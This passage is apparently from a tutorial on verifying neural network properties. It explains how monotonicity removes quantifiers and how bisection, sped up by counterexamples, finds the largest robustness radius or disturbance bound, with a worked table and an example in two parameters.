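Some quantifiers disappear because larger values are always better, or always worse. The output of f never increases as u grows, so a suitable correction exists exactly when the largest one works:

∃u in [0,1] with f(x, u) ≤ 1 is equivalent to f(x, 1) ≤ 1.

A verifier can prove this monotonicity with two copies of f, as with monotonicity in x earlier. Another ordinary query checks whether f(x, 1) ≤ 1 for all x in [0,2]. If it returns an x with f(x, 1) > 1, every smaller correction also fails at that x, so the original property is false. A counterexample to a guessed witness would not be enough to show this.

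A similar argument applies to a robustness radius. A network that is robust within distance 0.2 of an input is also robust within 0.1. So to check that there exists a radius of at least 0.1 within which the network is robust, it is enough to test 0.1.

Finding the largest safe radius requires a search, and bisection is the simplest one. It starts with a radius at which the property holds and a larger one at which it fails, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the answer changes. Each test is an ordinary query with a fixed radius. Twenty tests narrow the interval to about a millionth of its original width.

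In the earlier example, the reference input was x = 0.5 and u = 1, both inputs could move by up to δ, and the output could change by at most 0.1. The exact limit is δ = 0.3. Starting from the interval [0, 1], bisection gives:

| Radius tested | Largest output | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | fails | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | holds | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | fails | 0.25 to 0.375 |
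| 0.3125 | 0.125 | fails | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | 0.0625 | holds | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

Counterexamples can speed this up. At radius 0.5, the solver might return x = 0.9 and u = 0.6, where the output is 0.3. Both inputs have moved by only 0.4, so every radius of 0.4 or more fails, and the upper end of the interval can drop to 0.4. A timeout doesn't show which half to keep, so the verifier can then report only the largest radius it has proved and the smallest one it has refuted.

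Bisection also works when the property for each parameter value has alternating quantifiers, provided another method decides that property. For example, a search for the largest b such that every disturbance in [0, b] has a suitable correction could test each value of b using a loop with model-based projection. If the tests use a fixed witness function instead, a test may fail even though suitable corrections exist, so the search gives only a lower bound on the largest b. The function π(x) = x/4, for instance, works up to b = 4/3, although the largest b is 2.

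With two parameters, there is usually no single largest value. If corrections may go up to c instead of 1, the property holds exactly when b ≤ 1 + c. Bisection on b with c fixed finds one point on the boundary b = 1 + c. An engineer who wants the whole boundary must repeat the bisection for many values of c or eliminate the quantifiers.
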